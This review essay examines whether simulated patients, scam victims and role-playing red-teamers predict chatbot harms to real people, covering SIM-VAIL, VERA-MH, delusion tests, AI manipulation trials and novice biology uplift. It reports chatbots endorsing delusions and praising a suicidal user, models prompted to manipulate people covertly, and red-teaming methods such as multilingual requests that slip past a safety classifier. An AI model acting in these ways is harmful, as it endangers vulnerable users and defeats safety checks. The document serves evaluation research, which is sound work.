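*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, the most ambitious test of this kind. It examines harm that builds up over a conversation. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether something is contaminated, the chatbot reassures them, and the brief relief encourages them to ask again. Each reply looks kind, but together the replies reinforce the compulsion.

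The researchers created 30 profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or a risky action approved. They used the auditing tool Petri to have a language model play each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Judge models scored the chatbots on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk, including failing to respond to signs of self-harm, encouraging dependence and making symptoms sound glamorous.

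Nearly every profile drew worrying replies from at least one chatbot, and the risk tended to grow as conversations went on. In the preprint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for concerning behavior and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

The journal also published the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer was not persuaded that the results were valid, because language models had produced both the conversations and most of the scores. A single psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, had done the main human check. In response, the authors recruited 27 doctors through Prolific. The doctors gave 491 ratings of single exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply.

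The doctors gave the simulated messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. The doctors and the judge model also rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were. The correlation was 0.49 between a doctor and the judge model, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The authors conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

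That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because individual doctors' ratings are noisy. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, a judge that perfectly captured what doctors have in common would correlate with any one of them at √0.41, or about 0.64. The actual judge's correlation was roughly three-quarters of that, which is respectable but leaves room for errors that the doctors as a group would not make.

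The realism ratings are also limited. The doctors knew that a machine had written the messages, which may have made them stricter. But they saw one message at a time and judged whether they could imagine a real person saying it to a chatbot. A message can pass even if hardly anyone would send it, and ten messages that each pass can still make an implausible conversation. The authors nevertheless cite the ratings, and the agreement between doctors and judge, as reasons to consider concerns about validity "minimal".

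The doctors' ratings are therefore evidence of face validity (whether simulated patients seem realistic), whereas Bean and colleagues tested predictive validity (whether simulated patients predict what happens to real people). Nobody knows how the simulated patients in that study would have scored on a realism scale, but a high score would not have changed the slopes.

Another reviewer objected that the authors had not demonstrated a loop, since a chatbot might get worse over time whatever the user wrote. The authors responded with an experiment on 518 conversations. When they rewrote the user's message to be calmer, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning. When they replaced a concerning reply with a safer one, later replies were also less concerning, by 0.68 points on a ten-point scale one turn later and 0.42 points after five turns. This is good evidence that chatbots respond to what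 users write. The evidence for the other half of the loop, in which the chatbot makes a vulnerable person worse, still comes from a simulated user instructed to keep pressing. The authors acknowledge that a conclusive analysis of users' behavior would need realistic simulators and validated ways of scoring that behavior.

The same reviewer pointed out that some people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, while the simulated conversations lasted at most ten turns. The authors extended the conversations that had stopped early to the full ten turns, which changed the scores little. They acknowledged two limitations: the conversations were short, and they had tested the models through a developers' interface, without the memory and safeguards of the consumer products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two kinds of access directly, because researchers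 almost never test the consumer versions that people use.

A third criticism was that each profile reduces a disorder to its core features, although people express the same disorder differently depending on their culture, education and other factors. The authors agreed and now describe their results as a "risk floor". This makes sense as a minimum number of kinds of failure, but not as a minimum failure rate. As the University of Oxford says in its announcement of the study, the simulated users deliberately put chatbots under pressure, so the results do not show how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The real rate could well be lower.

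### Suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports a more demanding human check of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Three language models played ten simulated users, who differed in suicide risk and in how openly they disclosed it, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three licensed clinicians from Spring Health, the mental-health company where Bentley works, read each conversation in full and rated it.

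The clinicians agreed fairly well on how safely the chatbots had behaved, with agreement of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge model's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The judge models were weaker on the worst behavior, catching 77% to 85%, depending on the model, of what most clinicians considered to have high potential for harm. The most common serious failing, in 53% of clinicians' ratings, was that the chatbot did not find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

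The simulated users performed worse than the judge. Clinicians gave them 3.43 out of 5 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. These scores are well below those for SIM-VAIL, perhaps because the clinicians were mental-health specialists who read whole conversations. Several said the simulated users repeated themselves, which nobody could notice from a single message. Spring Health has since changed the simulation to reduce repetition.

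A more serious problem is that the simulated users often did not disclose their thoughts as instructed. Clinicians rated disclosure as low, moderate or high, and their ratings matched the instructed level 36.5% of the time. Random guessing would match about a third of the time. Bentley notes that users who disclose little are the hardest to recognize as being at risk. If a simulated user meant to be guarded keeps mentioning suicide, a chatbot can pass that part of the test without being able to recognize risk in people who disclose little. The judge's agreement score of 0.81 would not reveal this problem.

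### Users built from reported delusions

Some researchers base simulated users on reported cases of "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that a chatbot seems to trigger or reinforce. An early example, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), uses 12-turn scripts in which a user moves from ordinary questions to a fixed delusion.

Real cases usually take much longer. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, therefore used 116-turn conversations. A researcher played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who believes that reality is a computer simulation (404 Media, *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*). The team drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They tested five models at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns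 and after all 116.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best and became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. When Lee wanted help explaining his discovery to his family, Gemini warned him that they might try to medicate him or lock him down. GPT-5.2 refused to present the delusion as fact and drafted a letter in which Lee said he was not okay and could not carry this alone.

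*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes this test for covering only five models and for adapting Lee's messages to the conversation. Adapting the messages is more realistic, but two models may then receive different messages, and part of the difference between their scores may come from the person playing Lee. A fixed script avoids this problem but can't respond to what the model says.

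*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of simulated users to test how a delusion changes models' replies. The researchers had a language model recombine details from 40 reported cases into 30 personas, then ran each persona twice, once with a delusion and once with the same level of distress but no delusion. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusional content in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. When the user had no delusion, every model did so in fewer than 6%. The delusion also made some models much less likely to direct a distressed user to sources of help.

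As in comparisons between models, faults that affect both versions equally should largely cancel out. But pairing can't correct a fault in how the simulated user expresses the delusion. Two raters trained in clinical psychology checked a sample of the messages, and their agreement with the intended label was high for distress (0.81) but only moderate for delusion (0.57).

Results from real conversations suggest that simulated ones may understate the problem. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm, and had current models write the next reply. In *DelusionEval*, Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions at a rate of 11.9%, more than twice its rate in the simulated conversations. The two studies define endorsement differently, and the real conversations already contained bad replies from an earlier chatbot. But short simulations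 leave out that kind of history. When the researchers included 350 more of the preceding messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Basing a persona on real cases makes its beliefs plausible, but those cases come from conversations that went badly enough for someone to report. Many other people may have had similar conversations without being harmed. Researchers can therefore use these tests to compare how models respond to someone like Lee, but not to estimate how many such users would be hurt.

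### Is a dangerous reply a failure whoever receives it?

A test can show that a failure exists even if it predicts nothing about people, as long as a person could plausibly have sent the messages. When Lee spoke of suicide, Grok praised his clarity and his "readiness". We can tell that a chatbot should not write this without running a clinical trial.

This gives realism ratings a proper use, but the raters should read the whole conversation, as they did for VERA-MH, because the reply depends on everything before it.

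Whether simulated patients predict real outcomes is less clear when experts disagree about which replies are dangerous. In the VERA-MH study, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who considered a reply best practice and another who saw high potential for harm. A SIM-VAIL reviewer noted that good therapists deliberately validate the feelings of people with psychosis, and that most untrained people would reassure someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The authors agreed that both can be therapeutic, depending on context and repetition. Whether such a reply is a failure therefore depends on who receives it and how that person reacts, which the simulation has to predict.

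A lack of dangerous replies also does not show that people are safe. In most of the conversations that Bean and colleagues studied, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. An evaluator checking only for dangerous text would have passed many of these conversations, even though the participant then gave a wrong answer. Evaluators can detect such failures only if they record what the person decides.

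### What a transcript leaves out

Even a transcript of a real conversation is weak evidence of harm. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that clinicians can't reliably read a person's mental state from text. A calm person and a highly agitated one may write much the same thing. Some of the patients at greatest risk say the least, while some patients whose writing seems cut off from reality pose no danger to anyone. A person can also lose sleep or withdraw from friends because of a chatbot that never writes anything unsafe.

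Morrin, who also worked on the test with Lee, does not conclude that evaluators should stop scoring transcripts. Evaluators can use the scores to identify replies that nobody should receive and to find where a conversation starts to go wrong. But the scores have no equivalent of the injury risk curves for crash test dummies. SIM-VAIL can give a reply 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior, but no one has measured whether people who receive a 7 end up worse off more often than people who receive a 3.

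Models reproduce real people's answers poorly, so having simulated patients fill in a depression questionnaire before and after the conversation would not supply the missing data. Morrin proposes asking real people, after short conversations, how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue, and then following their sleep and behavior. Experiments on severe harm would be unethical, so under this proposal clinicians would report suspected cases. Patients who consent would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

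## Can simulated victims show how easily people are persuaded or deceived?

Simulated victims may help researchers rank persuasive messages, but there is little evidence that they can show how many people would be persuaded or deceived. Some are persuaded by repetition alone, while others resist arguments that work on real people. Most of the evidence in their favor comes from survey experiments, where language models predict average effects well. Researchers have measured persuasion directly in trials with thousands of people, but no published study appears to have run the same scam on both simulated and real victims.

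A simulated victim is harder to get right than a simulated customer or patient. A simulated patient mainly has to describe a problem as a real patient would, but a simulated victim also has to change its mind by the right amount, at the right point in the conversation and in response to the right things. Real people have beliefs before the conversation starts and may act on new ones after it ends, whereas a prompted model has no savings to lose and its "belief" is just the number it writes when asked.

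### How evaluators build simulated victims

OpenAI's MakeMePay, reported in its 2024 system cards, is an early test with a simulated victim. One language model plays a con artist and talks to another that plays the target. OpenAI tells the target that it has received $100 and may use the money however it likes, including by paying the other player. OpenAI measured how often the target paid and what share of the money it gave away.

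The $100 existed only in the prompt, so the target model lost nothing by paying. Its training as an assistant may also have made it unusually agreeable or unusually alert to fraud. The test measured how well one model could get money out of another, and OpenAI would have needed human targets to learn whether it could do the same with people.

Later simulations give the victim a personality. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) describes one, SE-VSim, which varies victims' personality traits to study who is susceptible. The paper's own dataset contains 3,201 simulated scam conversations with victims aged 65 to 85. Each victim's persona specifies a living situation, level of trust, awareness of scams, skill with technology and emotional tendency. One victim, Helen, is 71, moderately trusting and vaguely aware of scams. When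 a caller asks for her card number, she suggests calling the number on the back of the card instead.

The instructions also give each victim a target outcome, which steers the conversation without fixing how it ends. In the finished dataset, 17% of victims complied fully, but that figure depends partly on how often the researchers set compliance as the target. This is acceptable for the dataset's purpose, training scam detectors, but using the figure to estimate how many 71-year-olds would comply would be circular. The outcomes were also hard to label. The program that first labeled them counted remarks such as "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance, and the researchers had to change 49.8% of its labels.

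Giving a simulated victim personality traits also builds in assumptions, even without a target outcome. A model told that its character knows about scams will presumably act as if that knowledge protects the character. A simulation built on that assumption would have missed the results of *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people worked with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. About 75% felt confident that they could spot risks from AI, but only 8.6% noticed the attack, and in some scenarios experts were more easily deceived than other participants.

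Other researchers tell the model very little about the victim. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models played scammers and ordinary users in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns. The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, depending on the language, and the victim identified it in 33% to 38%. Outcomes also varied significantly with the model that played the victim. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates of how well real scams work.

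### Too gullible or too stubborn

Two studies by overlapping teams ran persuasion tests on both people and stand-ins, and the stand-ins erred in opposite directions.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, and participants rated the claim again after each message from GPT-5. About half of them barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went part of the way back. Simulated victims could match the average change without reproducing either pattern.

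The researchers compared two main kinds of simulated target. One was an ordinary prompted model, and the other kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities for the main claim and a few related ones. At each turn, a language model split the persuader's message into separate points, the network adjusted its probabilities, and a language model wrote a reply based on the change.

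To see whether the targets were too easy to move, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary target moved 0.076 more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network target moved 0.069 less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary target moved by 0.003 in response to GPT-5 and by 0.89 in response to repetition. The researchers did not try repetition on people, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their minds so completely, though probably few would have.

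The choice of target also changed which persuaders looked most dangerous. The six persuaders were five recent language models and a program that repeated a single sentence. The program ranked second with the ordinary target and last with the network. A developer who used the ordinary target could conclude that four leading models are less persuasive than the program.

It is less clear that the network target predicts people better. A judge model gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the ordinary target's. But the researchers also gave each target the starting beliefs of real people who had discussed one claim, and compared its final beliefs with theirs. The network's average error was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary target's 0.145. Using another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151.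 Moore, Goodman and colleagues treat this comparison as a pilot, since it covers one claim and 76 people.

A target that follows strict rules can be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts about the proposals to reveal. The first target was a program with assigned values. It changed its choice only if the revealed facts made another proposal better by those values. It answered questions but never volunteered information. The researchers then had people play the same role, and finally let people act on their own views. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded when they were not told what the target knew or wanted.

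| Target | OpenAI's o3 as persuader | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6% | 29% |
| People playing the same role | 51% | 34% |
| People acting on their own views | 43% | 37% |

o3 looked far less persuasive than a human when the target was the program, but it did at least as well as a human when the targets were people. The people chose sensibly, almost never making a worse choice than the program would have made with the same facts. They told the persuader what they wanted without being asked, and they may have been willing to go along with its choice when they lost nothing by it. The human results are imprecise because the researchers had to exclude many games, leaving between 23 and 57 for each figure. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 6% and 51%.

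### Relying on an unfinished answer

An AI can also mislead people without arguing with them, if they accept an answer they should have checked. In Rel-A.I., a study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on the finished answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and each answer began with confident, moderate or doubtful wording, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". This gives 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and confidence level.

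In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the study with language models instead of people. They gave four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters a choice between relying and looking up, and recorded the probability of each option. They asked every question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect a model's choice. Mistral Small came closest to the human rates but missed them by an average of 22.5 percentage points. The table shows reliance on confident answers for Mistral Small and the largest model.

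| Subject | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 36.4% | 62.8% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.6% | 13.1% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 49.1% | 42.7% |
| Law | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |

A developer might only want to know in which subjects people trust an AI too readily, rather than the exact rates, so Wang and Hu compared every pair of subjects. People relied on confident answers about mathematics 6.8 points more often than on those about law. The difference was close to that for Mistral Small, at 9.8 points, but was 53.4 points for Qwen 72B. People also relied on answers about mathematics 1 point more often than on those about philosophy, whereas Mistral Small relied on the mathematics answers 9.4 points less often.

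Across all pairs and all three kinds of wording, Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points. On this question, the simulation was less accurate than assuming that people rely equally on every subject, which gives an error of 4.6 points. The researchers estimate that a second group of 50 people would have had an error of about 3.5 points.

The models also greatly underestimated the effect of confident wording. On average, people relied on confident answers 77 points more often than on doubtful ones, but the difference for Mistral Small was only 32 points. This error matters more for safety than the differences between subjects, because a test with Mistral Small as the user would make an overconfident chatbot look much less dangerous than it is.

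Wang and Hu also tested four smaller models by having them write their decisions. The smallest looked up every answer. Another, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on nearly every confident answer. Giving Phi a range of personas, such as people who do or don't usually check answers, reduced its error on the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who looked only at the rates would have thought the personas improved the simulation.

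The replication tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might do better. The original study did not publish which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The human differences between subjects are also uncertain, with only eight of the 30 clearly distinguishable from chance, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the errors on the rates and on the effect of wording.

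### Why a high correlation can hide wrong effects

The best evidence for simulation comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4's forecasts were at least as accurate as people's. This is good evidence that a model can predict which of several messages will most affect the average survey respondent.

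Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. It stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added:

predicted effect = a + b · actual effect, with b > 0

Suppose four messages change people's support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but each is five times too large. A company that used the simulation and treated a change of 10 points or more as dangerous would flag three of the messages, even though the largest real change is 4 points. The simulations by Park and colleagues overstated effects by about as much. Changing the experimental condition may also change what sort of person a simulated respondent represents, which would distort the effect further.

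A correlation can also be high because the model reproduces one large, easy pattern. In the Rel-A.I. replication, Qwen 72B's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's, although its average error on the differences between subjects was 19.6 points. Most of the variation in the human rates comes from the wording, and Qwen, like people, relied more on confident answers. A rule that ignored the subject and used the average human rate for each kind of wording would have a rank correlation of 0.94.

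The experiments in Hewitt's sample were also simpler than a conversation with a manipulative chatbot. The same summary reports low correlations for field experiments, which test people in everyday settings, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. By contrast, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, though it did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Predicting an outcome is easier than predicting the size of an effect, however, and these experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

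### What trials with real people measure

In the broadest trials of AI manipulation so far, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The rest read cards that favored one side. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and could use some of their bonus payment to act on it, for example by donating to a campaign. They learned only at the end that the campaigns, investments and supplements were fictitious.

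One version of Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and another was given the same kind of goal but told not to deceive. Among people who began on the opposite side of a policy question, 46% switched after talking to the second version, compared with 31% of those who read cards. 14.6% gave up part of their bonus, compared with 12.1% of the card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. On investments, 62% switched, compared with 35% of the card readers, and 60% staked their extra bonus on their choice, compared with 52%. In both cases, people's stated views changed more than what they did with their money. On health supplements, this version of Gemini was no more persuasive than the cards.

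A simulated victim that only reports its beliefs would not show whether a person who changed their mind would also pay. Counting a model's manipulative tactics would not show this either. In the policy conversations, Gemini used such tactics in 30.3% of replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8% without those instructions, but it persuaded people about equally well in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because people noticed them.

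Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants, whose personas set how much they knew and how readily they accepted advice. Gemini used manipulative tactics much more often with them than with real participants, in 64.5% of replies when instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when not. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers could prompt Gemini to be more adversarial when no real person would see the replies. They don't report whether the simulated participants changed their minds, so the comparison can't show whether simulated participants were easier to persuade than real ones.

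Other large experiments have measured changes in political views. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that an AI's persuasiveness depended more on how many facts it offered than on its size or on tailoring messages to the individual. Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland mainly with facts and evidence. A simulated voter who responded mostly to flattery or emotional pressure would lead a developer to focus on those tactics instead of on persuasion through facts.

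### Money, loneliness, fatigue and time

Real scams differ from all these tests in whom they target and how long they last. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and five who had been scammed. In the scams it covers, workers build a friendship or romance over weeks or months before anyone mentions a serious investment. They look for people who are lonely, responsive and able to pay, and drop those who express doubts or reply rarely.

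This selection makes an average success rate misleading. Suppose that 2% of people would send money after a month of friendly messages. A simulated "ordinary user" who resists 98% of the time would be accurate but would make the scam look nearly harmless. If scammers can identify susceptible people in the first few days, though, most of the people they message for the full month may send money. A simulation would have to include both the screening and the people who pass it, and researchers have little data on how those people respond.

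Gressel and colleagues also ran one of the few long trials. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, believing that both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

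The trial had so few people that the size of the gap is very uncertain. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The trial had no shorter version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the week of contact mattered. The volunteers were not chosen for loneliness, and installing the app cost them nothing. Still, a week is much closer to a real scam than the ten turns Yuan and colleagues allowed.

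Realistic financial losses are hard to include even in trials with people. Google DeepMind's participants could give up a bonus of a few dollars, while victims of these scams often lose tens of thousands. No ethics board would let researchers put someone's savings at risk, so even the human trials provide little evidence about what people do when they could lose that much. Someone might give away $3 out of politeness but check carefully before sending $30,000, while someone else might send a second $30,000 in the hope of recovering the first. A model with an imaginary balance has neither motive because it has no real money to protect or recover.

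Fatigue has received the least attention. A person who has been answering messages for weeks, or late at night after work, may stop checking what they are told. A developer can instruct a model to write short, tired replies, but the model does not tire as the messages accumulate. The developer would also have to decide how much less careful a tired victim becomes, and none of these studies measured that in people.

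## Can testers playing a part stand in for real attackers, novices and children?

Testers can show that a model will give a dangerous answer, whoever they are. Their results are much weaker evidence of how often real attackers, novices or children would get such an answer, or what they would do with it. Testers who imitate attackers work to a brief and a deadline. Experts who write test questions already know what a novice would need to ask, and adults who pose as 13-year-olds know which answers they are looking for.

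### Scripts, programs and people as attackers

Developers can imitate an attacker with a fixed set of harmful requests, with a language model that writes and revises its own requests, or with a team of people. A fixed set makes models easy to compare because they all receive the same requests, but it can find only the failures its writers thought of. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a red team should also discover new failures, so it scores an automated attacker partly on how many of six threat categories the attacker covers and how much its discoveries differ from known attacks.

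Automated attackers search faster than people. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) notes that they also find more vulnerabilities on several standard benchmarks, at lower cost. But these benchmarks measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers drew up in advance, so a program can do better on them without finding any harm missing from the list.

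Human red teams are slow and expensive, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that they can be inconsistent and miss some kinds of attack. But a person who knows how people use a product in a particular place may recognize a harm that nobody had listed. It makes sense to use programs to search known categories of harm and people to look for new ones.

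Even human red teams lack much of what makes real attackers dangerous. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and instructions for human testers often listed things they must not do. A determined attacker can take months and ignore such rules. But a tester can stop once the model has produced harmful text, while an attacker still has to use it.

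### What red teams look for

Instructions strongly affect what a red team finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions ranged from a general request to "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms with definitions.

To measure how instructions affect attacks, Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, which differed in the risk they named and how precisely they named it. They used the same attacking model to generate 100 attacks from each version and tried every attack on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Features of the instructions, such as their length and whether they defined the harm, predicted how often the attacks succeeded. A developer could therefore report fewer failures just by changing the instructions. The researchers conclude that results can't be interpreted without the instructions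 that produced them. However, their attacker was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same changes would affect people.

Testers' backgrounds also affect which attacks they look for. Gaikwad compares AI red teaming with cryptography, where for about two decades academics judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 the researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from implementation errors, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. His explanation was that people with mathematical training look for mathematical attacks. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered whole new classes of attack, such as recovering a secret key by timing how long a computer takes to use it.

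One bias in AI testing is toward English. Gaikwad sent the small open model Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. An automatic classifier marked none of the model's English replies as unsafe. When Gaikwad machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the classifier marked 35 of 375 replies as unsafe (9.3%). No native speakers checked the labels, and some of the difference may come from poor translation. But an English-speaking team that ran only the original test could have reported a perfect score and had no reason to look further.

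### Why a failed attack proves little

Although a successful attack proves that a failure exists, an unsuccessful one shows only that those messages didn't work on that occasion. A real attacker can think about the refusal and try something else.

Persistence matters even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

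P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each request has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A test with 75 requests then has a 47% chance of finding no failures, but someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the figures predict, and one who keeps making the same mistake will do worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass existing defenses, though it cautions that human and automated attackers are hard to compare because people vary widely in skill and programs make far more attempts.

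A model may also refuse a scripted request because it recognizes the test, which would make the failed attack even less informative.

Researchers can still use red teams to compare systems. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran multi-step attack scenarios against the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. If one product gives far more harmful replies than another in such an audit, it is probably easier to misuse, even if no real attacker would follow those scenarios. The comparison would be unfair if one developer had trained its model on the scenarios. An audit like this also couldn't measure how often attacks succeed in real use.

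### Why experts' questions are a poor test of help for novices

Some of the worst imagined misuse involves people who want to cause harm but lack the skill, such as a novice who asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. Developers often assess this risk by giving models difficult biology questions written by experts. A model that does badly probably can't help much, but a novice may still get little use from one that does well.

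In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) explain why experts may be poor stand-ins for novices. An expert who asks a question in the correct technical terms has already done part of the work by identifying the problem. A novice may not know what to ask, which follow-up questions would help, or when the model's answer is wrong. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had similar trouble describing medical problems to chatbots.

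Giving real novices the same kind of written test is more realistic. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. But the novices were given questions that were already written, and answering them required no laboratory skill.

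### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial in which novices did harmless laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

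The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

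The main outcome was completing all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

Despite its size, the trial had too few successes to show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the actual rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

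Other results suggest that AI helped a little. With it, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Participants with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

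The conversations show why expert-written questions can mislead. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the study, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

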